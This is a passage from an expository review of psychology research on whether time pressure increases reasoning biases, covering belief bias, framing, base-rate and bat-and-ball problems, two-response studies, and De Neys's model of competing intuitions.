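If belief bias occurs because people fail to deliberate, those with more working memory should have an advantage mainly on problems where belief and logic conflict. Robison and Unsworth found that people with more working memory were somewhat more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.23) but no less biased by belief, and a second experiment with 122 students gave the same result. Low working memory therefore seemed more like a source of random error than of bias. De Neys, by contrast, found that an extra memory task impaired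 reasoning only on conflict problems. Perhaps occupying people's working memory affects their reasoning differently from having less of it to begin with.

In Robison and Unsworth's first experiment, which involved no time pressure, students who took longer were more accurate on the conflict problems (a correlation of 0.32) but not on the others (0.03). Similarly, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *When logic and belief collide*, found that the people with the most belief bias responded quickly even without a deadline. Dual-system theory would predict both patterns. But people who choose to answer quickly may also be less interested or less skilled, so these correlations are weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns people to a deadline.

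Some errors in causal reasoning do not seem to depend on time pressure either. Suppose a friend has a headache that only flu or drinking could have caused. Learning that the friend had not been drinking should make flu much more likely, but people tend to adjust their estimates too little. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) taught people about small causal systems of this kind, then gave them 6, 9 or 20 seconds to estimate each probability.

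In the first experiment, participants' estimates were off by an average of 14.5 percentage points with a 6-second deadline and 12.6 points with a 20-second deadline. But the deadline did not affect how well they allowed for the other cause. When they learned that this cause was absent, they should have raised their estimates by about 29 points, but they raised them by less than one point on average. The deadline also did not affect how often they relied on a fact that other information had made irrelevant. A second experiment gave the same results for both errors.

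Kolvoort and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to answers that were too close to 50%, which were also the ones people felt least confident about. This looks more like uncertainty than stronger reliance on a cue. The samples were small, with only 26 and 17 people left after the researchers excluded those with large average errors. A deadline also could have done little further harm, because people hardly allowed for the other cause even when they had 20 seconds. They may not have known how to, in which case extra time would not have helped.

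### Telling people to be quick

A much larger experiment returned to the classic problems. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, recruited 1,706 people online and gave each of them 12 problems, two for each of these biases:

- the conjunction fallacy, as in the Linda problem
- neglect of base rates
- neglect of denominators, as in the choice between two trays of marbles
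- probability matching, in which people who know that an outcome occurs 70% of the time predict it on 70% of occasions, although predicting it every time would be right more often
- default bias, a preference for whatever happens if one does nothing
- a bias in judging whether two things are related, in which people give too much weight to the cases where both are present

Lawson and colleagues assigned people to groups at random. The "fast" group had to give the first answer that came to mind, as quickly as possible. The "slow" group had to reflect deeply on each problem before answering. The control group was asked only for its best answers and could take as long as it liked, and another group could earn a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. (A fifth group answered every problem twice, first quickly and then after reflection.)

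| Group | People | Typical time per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 240 | 25.1 seconds | 52.2% |
| Control | 746 | 33.0 seconds | 58.9% |
| Bonus | 248 | 35.2 seconds | 60.6% |
| Slow | 237 | 40.8 seconds | 61.6% |

Telling people to hurry lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The often-quoted figure of 9.4 points is the difference between the fast and slow groups, so it combines the harm from hurrying with any benefit from reflecting.

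The benefit from reflecting was small and uncertain. The slow group scored 2.7 points higher than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the main analyses. The slow group also happened to know slightly more of the relevant rules, and when Lawson and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference was not significant in any analysis.

People who got none of the three questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) right solved 42.0% of the problems, while those who got all three right solved 70.4%. Each additional correct answer went with a gain of about 9.5 points, almost the same as the 9.4-point difference between the fast and slow groups. Most of that 9.4-point difference came from the harm done by hurrying, so it doesn't mean that an instruction to slow down can make someone a more reflective person.

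Knowing the rules made a much larger difference. At least a day before the main problems, every participant answered two easy questions about each rule. For example, one question about the conjunction rule asked whether Sally's car was most likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or to have both features. Nothing about Sally suggests a green car with Bluetooth speakers, so no stereotype conflicts with the rule.

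In the control group, people who answered both questions about a rule correctly solved 68.5% of the problems that required it, compared with 26.5% for those who missed both. Knowing a different rule predicted success less strongly, with accuracy rising from 35.6% to 66.3%. Knowing the required rule still predicted success after Lawson and colleagues controlled for CRT scores, numeracy and knowledge of the other rules. But they did not teach anyone the rules, so other differences between people may explain part of the result.

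If time pressure stops people from applying a rule, it should most impair the judgements of those who know the rule. The results were in this direction, but the main test was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Instructions to reflect did not help people who knew the rule any more than they helped others.

This experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure than its size suggests. Participants were told to answer fast but had no deadline, and they still took about 25 seconds per answer, only 8 seconds less than the control group. That is often long enough to deliberate, so the instruction may have changed how carefully people thought more than whether they had time to think.

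The experiment also cannot separate bias from noise, because nobody answered no-conflict problems under the speed instruction. The questions about Sally's car would have helped, but everyone answered them before being told to hurry. Lawson and colleagues chose problems on which the control group did at least as well as chance, so careless answers would lower the scores. If a random answer were right one time in three, random responses to about a quarter of the problems would be enough to explain the whole 6.7-point drop. The study therefore shows that telling people to hurry makes them less accurate on these problems, but not whether it makes them more biased.

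### One second to choose

Framing experiments separate bias from noise much better. In a framing effect, people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) tested 195 students at the University of California, Irvine, for *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, a working paper that appeared in *Psychological Science* the following year. On each trial, a student received an imaginary sum, such as $78, and chose between a gamble and a sure amount. The gamble might offer a 26% chance of keeping the whole $78 and a 74% chance of losing it all. The sure option was worded as either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", both of which leave the student with $20. Every student made some choices with no time limit and others with a one-second limit.

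| | Chose the gamble, no limit | Chose the gamble, one second |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option worded as "keep" | 40% | 31% |
| Sure option worded as "lose" | 59% | 65% |
| Difference | 19 points | 34 points |

The deadline made the wording more influential. Both percentages moved away from 50%, and the difference between them nearly doubled. If the deadline had only made students' choices more random, both percentages would have moved towards 50%. For example, if one choice in five had become a coin flip, students would have gambled 42% of the time with the "keep" wording and 57% with the "lose" wording, so the difference would have shrunk to 15 points.

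The instructions and feedback in this experiment also differed between the trials with and without a deadline. Without a limit, most students were told to maximise their money, and all of them learned after each choice how much they had earned. In the hurried trials they were told only to respond quickly. Guo and colleagues removed these differences in a second experiment, which kept the overall goal and the feedback the same throughout and paid people according to their results. With a limit of 1.25 seconds, the effect of the wording grew from 13 to 18 points, though there were only 13 participants, who each came for several sessions. In a third experiment, with 52 people, the effect was 4 points when they had three seconds and 14 points when they had one.

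Other studies have found the reverse. Guo and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects, including in the disease problem. They suggest that people with 40 seconds may use different strategies from people with one second. In a study of 86 people, *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) found pronounced framing effects among those with high working memory capacity but not among those with low capacity. They suggest that people with more capacity may think about the wording in more detail and so be more influenced by it. Framing effects may therefore have more than one source, and a very short deadline may not affect every source in the same way.

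### Less reasoning or less reading?

Hurried people may also fail to read part of the problem, and someone who has seen only one of two options can't compare them, however well they reason. An increase in bias under time pressure therefore doesn't prove that hurry cuts deliberation short.

Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated Guo and colleagues' main experiment while recording where people looked. The effect of the wording again increased under time pressure, from 12 percentage points to 30. The change came entirely from the "keep" version, in which people chose the gamble 52% of the time without a limit and 34% of the time with a one-second limit. In the "lose" version, they chose it 64% of the time in both conditions.

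The eye movements may explain this. People looked at an option only once before deciding in 54.4% of the hurried choices, compared with 11.7% of the unhurried ones. When they looked at only one option, they were very likely to choose it.

The wording also influenced where people looked. If they had chosen at random where to look, not reading the other option would have produced noise rather than bias. Each option was a pie chart, with different shades of grey for keeping and losing money, which people could presumably make out from the corner of their eye. In the "keep" version, where time pressure changed people's choices, they looked at the sure option first in 68% of hurried choices and 58% of unhurried ones. In the "lose" version, time pressure made no significant difference to where they looked first.

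People who looked at both options under time pressure tended to choose the one they saw second. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people accepted the first option if it seemed good enough and otherwise looked at the other. In most cases, people were indeed less likely to look at the second option when the first was worth more.

On this account, time pressure can make framing effects larger without interrupting a deliberate correction. The evidence has weaknesses, though. Roberts and colleagues predicted that looking at the sure option first would strengthen the effect of the wording, but they did not find this. After seeing the results, they proposed instead that people choose what they look at. People may also have looked first at an option they already preferred. And a glance drawn by a promising shade of grey is itself fast and automatic, so System 1 could still be involved. Even so,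 the experiment shows that a one-second limit greatly reduces how much people read, and anyone who attributes the extra bias to missing deliberation has to rule out reduced reading as the cause.

The format of the problem may also explain some of the disagreement between framing studies. Roberts and colleagues point out that time pressure has tended to increase framing effects when the options were pictures and to reduce them when there was more text.

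How easily people can find information also determines which heuristics they can use in a hurry. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, asked people which of two countries would have the higher economic output, based on seven statistics. They taught each person one of two heuristics:

- *Tallying* means counting how many statistics favour each country and choosing the one with more.
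- *Take-the-Best* means looking only at the most informative statistic, and moving to the next most informative if the countries are tied.

With a two-second limit, people followed Tallying as well as before, but those using Take-the-Best did much worse, even though Take-the-Best uses less information. The statistics appeared in a new order each time, so people using Take-the-Best had to search for the right one, whereas ticks and crosses made it easy to see which country was ahead on more statistics. In a second experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love changed the display to make the best statistic easy to find and counting harder, and the result reversed.

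Their first experiment also helps separate noise from a change in strategy, because the two heuristics gave opposite answers on every trial. People who switched from Take-the-Best to tallying would have followed Take-the-Best less than half the time. On average, participants' choices under the deadline matched the full Take-the-Best rule no better than chance. Most of the deadline's effect therefore looks like guessing, although a mixture of people following the rule and people tallying could give the same average. Participants were following instructions, so the experiment shows which strategies people can carry out in two seconds, not which ones they would choose.

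Incomplete reading could also explain part of Evans and Curtis-Holmes's original result. Students in Robison and Unsworth's first experiment, who had no deadline, took an average of 0.55 seconds per syllable on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. At that rate, the argument about college professors would take about 17 seconds. With a 10-second limit that includes reading time, some people might read the conclusion but only skim the premises. They could still tell whether they believed the conclusion, but they could not judge whether it followed from the premises.

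## Does a correct answer need slow thinking?

Many people get conflict problems right even in a hurry. In the experiment by Lawson and colleagues, people who had to give the first answer that came to mind still solved 52% of the problems. If only deliberation can produce correct answers, these people must have deliberated quickly. Alternatively, their first intuition may already have been correct.

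### The exclusivity assumption

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) questions the *exclusivity assumption*, the idea that only deliberation can produce certain answers. In research on biased judgement, these are the answers that follow the rule in a conflict problem, such as choosing the small tray of marbles over the large one.

The older evidence that people reach correct answers by correcting a wrong first answer is indirect. People who solve conflict problems tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and a deadline or a memory task often makes correct answers rarer. As Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?*, none of this shows that people who answer correctly think of the wrong answer first. They may start deliberating at once and never consider it. The crossed-out 10 cents that Frederick saw on test papers is more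 direct evidence, but he did not report how many people had crossed it out.

### Asking for two answers

In the *two-response procedure*, people give a hurried first answer to a problem and then an unhurried final one, so researchers can see what they thought first. When Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook used it in 2011, people rarely changed their first answer, which suggested that those who ended up right had been right from the start. But participants were only told to be quick, so some may have deliberated first. Later researchers set a deadline, but the problems were so long that they had to allow 12 seconds.

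Bago and De Neys shortened the problems and made deliberation harder in two ways. In the strictest of their four experiments, a trial with a conflict problem went like this:

1. Four dots appeared in a three-by-three grid for two seconds. The participant had to remember the pattern.
2. The screen named two groups, such as engineers and boxers. Two seconds later it added that a person drawn at random from the sample was "strong".
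3. After another two seconds, the group sizes appeared (995 engineers and 5 boxers), together with the question of which group the person more likely belonged to. The participant had three seconds to choose.
4. The participant rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.
5. The problem came back, and the participant could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer and a second rating.
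6. The participant picked out the dot pattern from four possibilities.

Remembering the dots takes up working memory. The three-second limit was based on the times of a separate group of 52 people, who only read the problems and clicked on an answer at random. They needed 2.9 seconds on average for the base-rate problems and 2.6 seconds for syllogisms, so three seconds left little time for anything but reading.

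Each of the other experiments used only one constraint, either an instruction to answer quickly, the deadline, or the dots. Altogether, 419 people recruited online took part. Each person got eight base-rate problems and eight syllogisms, and half of each set were conflict problems.

### Right from the start

Two answers to the same problem can follow four patterns. The counts below are for the conflict problems in the experiment that used both the deadline and the dots.

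| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 127 | 187 |
| Wrong | Right | 41 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 207 | 162 |
| **Share of correct final answers that were right from the start** | | 127 ÷ (127 + 41) = 76% | 187 ÷ (187 + 17) = 92% |

People who ended up right had usually been right after three seconds. If correct answers required deliberation, the first row would be almost empty and most correct final answers would be in the second. Across all four experiments, 75% of correct final answers to base-rate problems and 88% of those to syllogisms had been correct initially. De Neys reports the same pattern in studies of moral dilemmas and of choices between keeping money and sharing it.

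These percentages cover only correct answers, and most answers to the conflict problems were wrong. With unlimited time, people solved 40% of the conflict base-rate problems and 48% of the conflict syllogisms, compared with 94% and 77% of the no-conflict ones. Being wrong both times was the most common pattern, as the default-interventionist model predicts.

Some of the correct first answers must also have been lucky guesses, because each problem had only two options. Bago and De Neys reply that people who were guessing would have done equally badly on the no-conflict problems, but there 90% of base-rate answers and 73% of syllogism answers were right both times. People were also fairly consistent, with 60% showing the same pattern on every base-rate conflict problem they answered.

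That rules out guessing by everyone, but some people may still have guessed some of the time. The accuracy percentages for conflict and no-conflict problems give a rough idea of how much guessing there was. If every answer came from either the cue or a coin flip, guessing would raise accuracy on conflict problems and lower it on no-conflict problems by the same amount, so the two percentages would add up to 100. In the earlier algebra for hurried judgement, the two accuracies, as proportions, add up to 1 + *d*, where *d* is the chance that the answer comes from the rule.

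| | Conflict problems right | No-conflict problems right | Estimate of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, first answer | 33% | 92% | 25% |
| Base rates, final answer | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| Syllogisms, first answer | 46% | 77% | 23% |
| Syllogisms, final answer | 48% | 77% | 25% |

This estimate assumes that the cue is equally strong in both kinds of problem. It implies that about half of the correct first answers to conflict syllogisms were luck, so the 88% overstates how often people reasoned correctly from the start. Still, roughly a quarter of all first answers came from applying the rule. With unlimited time, that share rose only a little for syllogisms and by about nine percentage points for base-rate problems.

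Newman, Gibb and Thompson (2017) also found some early sensitivity to logic. Under a tight deadline, their participants were slightly more likely to accept valid inferences than invalid ones. The difference grew after they had time to reflect, so in that study deliberation did help them tell the two apart.

### When the rule gets in the way

Another way to test whether a rule works intuitively is to ask people to ignore it. This approach is modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. If the word "red" is in blue ink, they are slow to say "blue" because they cannot help reading the word. The ink colour interferes much less when they are asked to read the word instead.

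If people answer from belief first and consider probability only after deliberation, beliefs should interfere with judgements of probability but not the other way round. Pennycook, Trippas, Handley and Thompson (2014) gave people base-rate problems and told them to answer sometimes from the statistics and sometimes from their beliefs about what kind of person fits each group. The base rates interfered with answers from belief, even under time pressure. Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011) had found that when validity and belief conflicted in simple logical arguments, validity interfered with judgements of believability at least as much as belief interfered with judgements of validity.

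Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues used this method in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) to ask why people with greater cognitive ability do better on conflict problems. The usual explanation is that they are better at overriding a wrong intuition. If so, they should have an advantage when the task is to follow logic, but not when it is to follow belief. If they instead have better intuitions, logic should come to mind so readily that they have trouble ignoring it when the task is to follow belief.

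In the first experiment, 112 Canadian students each judged 64 arguments. Half the time the screen showed "LOGIC", and they judged whether the conclusion followed. Otherwise it showed "BELIEF", and they judged whether the conclusion was believable. One argument was that all cannons are pooblings and no pooblings are weapons, therefore some cannons are weapons. The conclusion is believable but does not follow. In the second experiment, 224 people answered base-rate problems using either statistics or stereotypes, half of them under a strict deadline.

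When logic or statistics conflicted with belief, people of high ability did better at following logic or statistics, while people of low ability did better at following belief. The deadline did not change this pattern. Skill at overriding an unwanted answer cannot easily explain the result, because people with that skill should also have been good at ignoring the base rates when told to.

In *The smart intuitor* (2020), Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys reached a similar conclusion using the two-response procedure. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.44 with being right from the start, but only at 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. Part of that difference may arise because corrections are rare in such studies, which leaves less variation for ability to predict.

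A rule can become intuitive through practice, as reading does. Someone who has compared many proportions may no longer need to work them out step by step. This would also explain why simple rules interfere with belief more than complicated ones. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which validity interfered with judgements of belief most when the arguments were easy. With the hardest arguments, belief interfered with judgements of validity more.

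### Do biased people notice the conflict?

People who give the wrong answer may also have some sense of the right one. Researchers test this by comparing conflict problems that people get wrong with no-conflict versions of the same problems. A person who thought only of the stereotype would treat both alike, because the stereotype is equally tempting in each. In most studies, people take longer over the conflict problems and feel less sure of their answers, which psychologists call *conflict detection*. De Neys notes that it also occurs under time pressure and memory load, but that some studies have failed to find it.

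In the four experiments by Bago and De Neys, people whose first and final answers to a base-rate problem were both wrong were about 6 points (out of 100) less confident in their first answer than people who got a no-conflict problem right. For syllogisms, the difference was too small to rule out chance. People who were right both times were also about 5 to 7 points less confident, which suggests that they too were drawn to the stereotype. The gap was largest, at more than 20 points, for people who started with the right answer and then switched to a wrong one.

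A drop of 6 points may reflect strong doubts in a few biased people and none in the rest, rather than a slight doubt in everyone. Lawson and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Frey, Johnson and De Neys that points this way. It included four neutral questions about base rates and conjunctions, with no misleading stereotype. People who did well on these were more likely to detect conflict consistently in the harder problems. It seems that people need to know a rule even to feel uneasy about breaking it.

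The doubt may also have little to do with logic. In *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, Valerjev and Dujmović (2023) set one stereotype against another, for example by describing a very tall and very intelligent person from a group that is half basketball players and half mathematicians. Their first experiment found no effect of conflict on speed or confidence. Their second found that people were slower and less confident when the stereotypes disagreed, after allowing for how strongly the two descriptions together favoured one answer. Slowness and doubt are therefore signs that two answers are competing, wherever each comes from. In a base-rate problem, the size of the number 995 could produce a competing answer in someone who has not thought about probability.

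### The bat and the ball again

Choosing the larger of two groups takes hardly any calculation. The bat-and-ball problem takes a little more, and it is the standard example of a problem where people have to correct their intuition. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) ran seven two-response studies of it, in which people first answered under a deadline while doing a memory task, then gave a final answer. Many of the people whose final answer was correct had also been correct the first time. Bago and De Neys suggest that these people use deliberation to verify a correct intuition.

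A pilot study by Lawson and colleagues gave a very different result. Of 88 people who answered the bat-and-ball problem twice, 8 were right the first time and 28 the second. So at most 8 of the 28 solvers (29%) were right from the start, and at least 20 had corrected a mistake. Participants were told to answer quickly but had no deadline and no dots to remember. They therefore had more opportunity to deliberate before their first answer than participants in the 2019 studies, which should have made correct first answers more common.

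The first answers in the pilot may understate what people can do quickly. A separate group in the pilot, told to answer quickly, gave only one answer, and 23 of 106 (22%) were right, compared with 9% of first answers in the group that answered twice. People who know they will get a second chance may put less effort into the first. It is equally possible that some people in the single-answer group ignored the instruction and checked their answer.

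Meyer and Frederick also doubt that intuition produces most correct answers to this problem. Their 2023 paper reports 59 studies with over 73,000 participants. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd explains that Meyer and Frederick accept that some people answer correctly without reflection, but dispute how often this happens and how people do it. Byrd's own results, from research in which people reason aloud, are closer to those of the 2019 studies. He found that about 20% to 80% of correct answers on reflection tests came without reflection, with the higher figures for the bat-and-ball problem.

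These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "without reflection" can mean either without correcting a first answer or without deliberating. Someone who immediately writes 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 never considers 10 cents and so has nothing to correct, but solving the equation uses working memory, so the answer still comes from deliberation. Byrd leaves open whether people who answer correctly without reflection solve the equation or use a shortcut. Either would be evidence against the idea that people reach the right answer by correcting a wrong one, but only the shortcut would be evidence against the exclusivity assumption.

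### How fast is fast enough?

Any correct first answer might have involved some quick deliberation, because three seconds may be long enough for it, even with a dot pattern to remember. In the 2017 experiments, people could also start reasoning about the syllogisms early, because the two premises appeared during the four seconds before the clock started. They could not do this with the group sizes in the base-rate problems, which appeared only when the clock started.

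De Neys replies that earlier researchers used the same methods, deadlines and memory tasks, to argue that correct answers need deliberation, and that the newer studies combine the two. Making the deadline shorter or the memory task harder typically does not change the results. The reply has some force, because if people can still deliberate with a three-second deadline and a dot pattern to remember, they must also have been able to deliberate within the 10-second limit in Evans and Curtis-Holmes's study of belief bias. That study's results would then be no better as evidence of how people answer by intuition alone.

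Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. De Neys cites the 52% accuracy of the hurried group in the main experiment by Lawson and colleagues as a sign that correct answers often come without deliberation, but those people took about 25 seconds per answer. Bago and De Neys also stress that the memory task did not make correct first answers rarer, and such answers were in fact slightly more common with it. But the people who had to remember dots also gave better final answers, even in the experiment where they no longer had to remember anything by then, so the groups probably differed in some other way. One possible reason is that Bago and De Neys discarded the 11% of trials on which people picked the wrong dot pattern, which may have removed answers from the least attentive participants.

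De Neys concedes that no experiment can settle the matter completely. Dual-system theory does not specify how many seconds deliberation takes, so a defender of exclusivity can always say that the deadline left enough time to deliberate. This makes the assumption impossible to refute, but also useless for predicting the effect of a particular deadline.

### A weaker assumption

The philosopher Aliya Dewey accepts much of this criticism but wants to keep part of the assumption. *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation* distinguishes producing an answer from selecting it. Both "boxer" and "engineer" may come to mind intuitively, but people who go by intuition may still tend to choose "boxer", and those who deliberate "engineer". This would also avoid De Neys's theoretical objection about how deliberation is triggered, because people could notice that two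 intuitive answers conflict before they begin to deliberate.

Dewey agrees that the two-response results rule out a strict link between answers and processes. The weaker claim is that some answers are more likely to come from one process than the other. Researchers need some assumption of this kind. For instance, to compare brain activity during intuition and deliberation, they first have to decide which answers came from each.

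The share of solvers who were right from the start gives a rough idea of how well a correct answer to a given problem indicates that someone changed their mind after deliberating. In the 2017 base-rate problems, only a quarter of the correct final answers were corrections, so a correct answer was a poor sign of a change of mind. In the bat-and-ball pilot, at least 71% were corrections, so a correct answer was a fairly good sign. The weaker assumption therefore has to be checked problem by problem.

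### What hurry takes away

If some people are right from the start, a deadline can remove only the correct answers that depend on further thought. In a two-response study, the benefit of extra time is the share of answers that people change from wrong to right minus the share they change from right to wrong. On the base-rate problems in the 2017 study, these shares were 10% and 3%, so accuracy rose by 7 percentage points.

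| Problems | Right at first | Right at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict syllogisms (Bago and De Neys, 2017) | 46% | 48% | 2 points |
| Conflict base-rate problems (Bago and De Neys, 2017) | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
| Twelve problems on six biases (Lawson and colleagues, main experiment) | 51% | 59% | 8 points |
| Bat and ball (Lawson and colleagues, pilot) | 9% | 32% | 23 points |

The claim that time pressure prevents correct answers is therefore close to true for the bat-and-ball problem, at least in the pilot, but mostly false for the short syllogisms and the base-rate problems. The difference may depend on how much work the rule requires. The larger group is obvious when the numbers are 995 and 5, though less extreme base rates may be harder to use quickly. The bat-and-ball problem requires splitting a total into two parts that differ by a fixed amount, which few people have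 practised.

The table may understate the benefit of time if people feel committed to their first answer. Lawson and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. People who answered twice got 59.1% of their final answers right, and the control group, who answered once at their own pace, got 58.9%.

People also blame hurry for many errors it does not cause. In the 2017 experiments, people who had given a wrong first answer to a conflict problem could reconsider it for as long as they liked. They corrected 15% of those answers on the base-rate problems and 11% on the syllogisms.

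## What makes a person stop and deliberate?

Having time to think does not guarantee that people will use it. Something also has to prompt them to deliberate.

Sometimes people deliberate because no answer comes to mind. Asked for the square root of 19,163, for example, most people have to work it out or give up. At other times an event contradicts what they expected. De Neys gives the example of someone who hears that a new colleague is called Sue, expects a woman, and then learns that the colleague is a man. The surprise makes them think again, perhaps about whether they misheard the name. It is harder to explain why someone would deliberate on a problem like the two trays of marbles, where an answer comes readily to mind and nobody says that it is wrong.

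### The switch problem

If intuition suggests the large tray and only deliberation can produce the answer "small tray", people can't notice that the two answers conflict until they have already deliberated. The conflict therefore can't be what makes them start deliberating. This is the *switch problem*, and De Neys argues that it follows from the exclusivity assumption. He finds this circularity, or some other fault, in each of the older accounts.

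The most common account is that System 2 monitors System 1's answers and intervenes when they conflict with its own. This is circular, since System 2 would already have to be running to detect the conflict that is supposed to start it. In a variant that De Neys once favoured, System 2 does only light checking until it finds a conflict. But if light checking is enough to find the correct answer, the small tray, then that answer doesn't need demanding thought. If it isn't enough, there is nothing to compare the intuitive answer with. Adding a third system to compare the other two doesn't help, because it can't compare them until System 2 has produced an answer.

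The parallel models of Sloman and Epstein avoid the circle by having both kinds of thinking run from the start. De Neys objects that this wastes effort on the many problems where intuition is right. Timing is also a problem, because people can't know whether the two answers conflict until deliberation finishes, and if they always wait for it, they lose the advantage of fast intuition.

The last option is that people never switch to deliberation unprompted and keep any answer that comes to mind. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it doesn't explain why some people get conflict problems right without help.

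The argument applies only to reliable signals. A person might start deliberating because a question is hard to read, without any idea of the right answer, but this signal would often come at the wrong time.

### Competing intuitions

De Neys's solution is to drop the exclusivity assumption. If years of schooling have made proportions familiar, the marble problem can bring both "large tray" and "small tray" to mind without deliberation. The conflict then arises within System 1, where people can sense it without effort.

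In this model each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on how well practised the link between the problem and the answer is. Uncertainty, *U*, is greatest when the two strengths are equal:

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference between them, regardless of which is larger. Deliberation starts when *U* passes a threshold. The examples below use an invented threshold of 0.75, so people deliberate when the strengths are less than 0.25 apart.

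| What comes to mind | Strengths | *U* | Deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one much stronger | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Two answers, nearly equal | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One strong answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| One weak answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |

If "large tray" has a strength of 0.9 for someone and "small tray" 0.3, that person picks the large tray without deliberating. With the strengths reversed, they pick the small tray, also without deliberating, so the model allows for people who are right from the start. It also fits the evidence that biased people are slightly less confident on conflict problems. Their uncertainty is 0.4 when the answers compete and 0.1 when only the large tray comes to mind, but neither is high enough to make them deliberate.

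Deliberation changes the strengths, and it ends when uncertainty falls back below the threshold. Suppose "large tray" starts at 0.7 and "small tray" at 0.6. If the person holds back "large tray" until its strength drops to 0.3, *U* falls to 0.7 and they settle on the small tray. Thinking can also increase uncertainty. If the person looks for a reason to prefer the large tray and finds none, its strength may fall to 0.65, which raises *U* to 0.95 and prolongs the search.

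People sometimes stop deliberating even though the conflict is unresolved. De Neys suggests that the harm of neglecting other tasks eventually outweighs the doubt. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, describe a similar idea, the *diminishing criterion model*, in which people insist on high confidence at first and settle for less as time passes. Their final confidence can be as low as 20%, even when they are free to answer "I don't know".

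De Neys considers the formula for *U* an oversimplification. Two competing intuitions with strengths of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two with strengths of 0.9, although the weaker conflict hardly seems worth deliberating about. One possible fix is to multiply *U* by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But this also makes uncertainty zero when nothing comes to mind, so the formula would predict that people never deliberate about problems such as finding the square root of 19,163.

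Measurement is a bigger difficulty. If researchers infer from a quick, confident answer that one intuition was much stronger than the other, they can't then use that difference to explain why the answer was quick. De Neys also concedes that there is little direct evidence that practice turns deliberate answers into intuitive ones.

### What a deadline would change

The model has consequences for hurried judgement, though the ones that follow are inferences from it and not experimental results.

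A deadline should make no difference to someone whose intuitions have strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, because they would have answered without deliberating anyway. It should matter to someone with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, who has to choose while the two answers are almost tied. That person will tend to follow the slightly stronger intuition, but a small random fluctuation could change the choice. Time pressure should therefore mostly affect the answers people are least sure of, and the extra errors should come from both bias and noise. If most people have one dominant intuition, right or wrong, a deadline will change few answers. This would explain why unlimited time added only 2 to 7 percentage points in Bago and De Neys's 2017 experiments.

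A very short deadline could increase bias without interrupting any deliberation. Intuitions take time to build up, and the rule-based one may start later. Suppose that after one second "large tray" has reached 0.7 and "small tray" only 0.2. Uncertainty is 0.5, so the person answers with little hesitation. A moment later, "small tray" might have reached 0.6 and prompted them to think.

An instruction to hurry could also work by raising the threshold for deliberation. If it rose from 0.75 to 0.95, strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 would no longer start deliberation, however much time was available. This might explain why people in Lawson and colleagues' experiment did worse when told to be quick, even though they had no deadline. De Neys agrees with commentators that motivation and the effort of thinking may affect the threshold, and that it may vary between people.

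### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson proposed another trigger in 2009. She argued that an intuitive answer comes with a *feeling of rightness*, a sense of how likely it is to be correct, and that people deliberate when this feeling is weak. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook tested this in 2011 by asking people to answer quickly, rate the feeling, and then give a final answer. Faster initial answers felt more right, and people reconsidered them less.

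Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) found the same pattern in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*. In their first experiment, 40 students judged 48 logical arguments twice and rated how right their first answers felt on a seven-point scale. The answers they later changed averaged 3.9, compared with 5.4 for those they kept. They also spent longer rethinking answers they had rated lower (a correlation of −0.44).

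Stewart and colleagues also tested what kind of speed makes an answer feel right. On half the trials they slowed the mouse pointer, which added about three seconds to the first response. The average rating was 5.1 at both pointer speeds, so the feeling seems to depend on how quickly an answer comes to mind rather than how quickly a person can give it. But the time people took to start responding was only weakly related to the feeling (a correlation of −0.17), so speed can't be its only source.

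*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) reports similar links for base-rate problems. Faster first answers felt more right, and stronger feelings of rightness predicted less rethinking. These are correlations, and a hard problem could produce both a weak feeling of rightness and a long pause without one causing the other.

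How easily an answer comes to mind is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Ackerman and Thompson point out that quick answers feel right whether or not they are. This would explain why so many people accept "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem.

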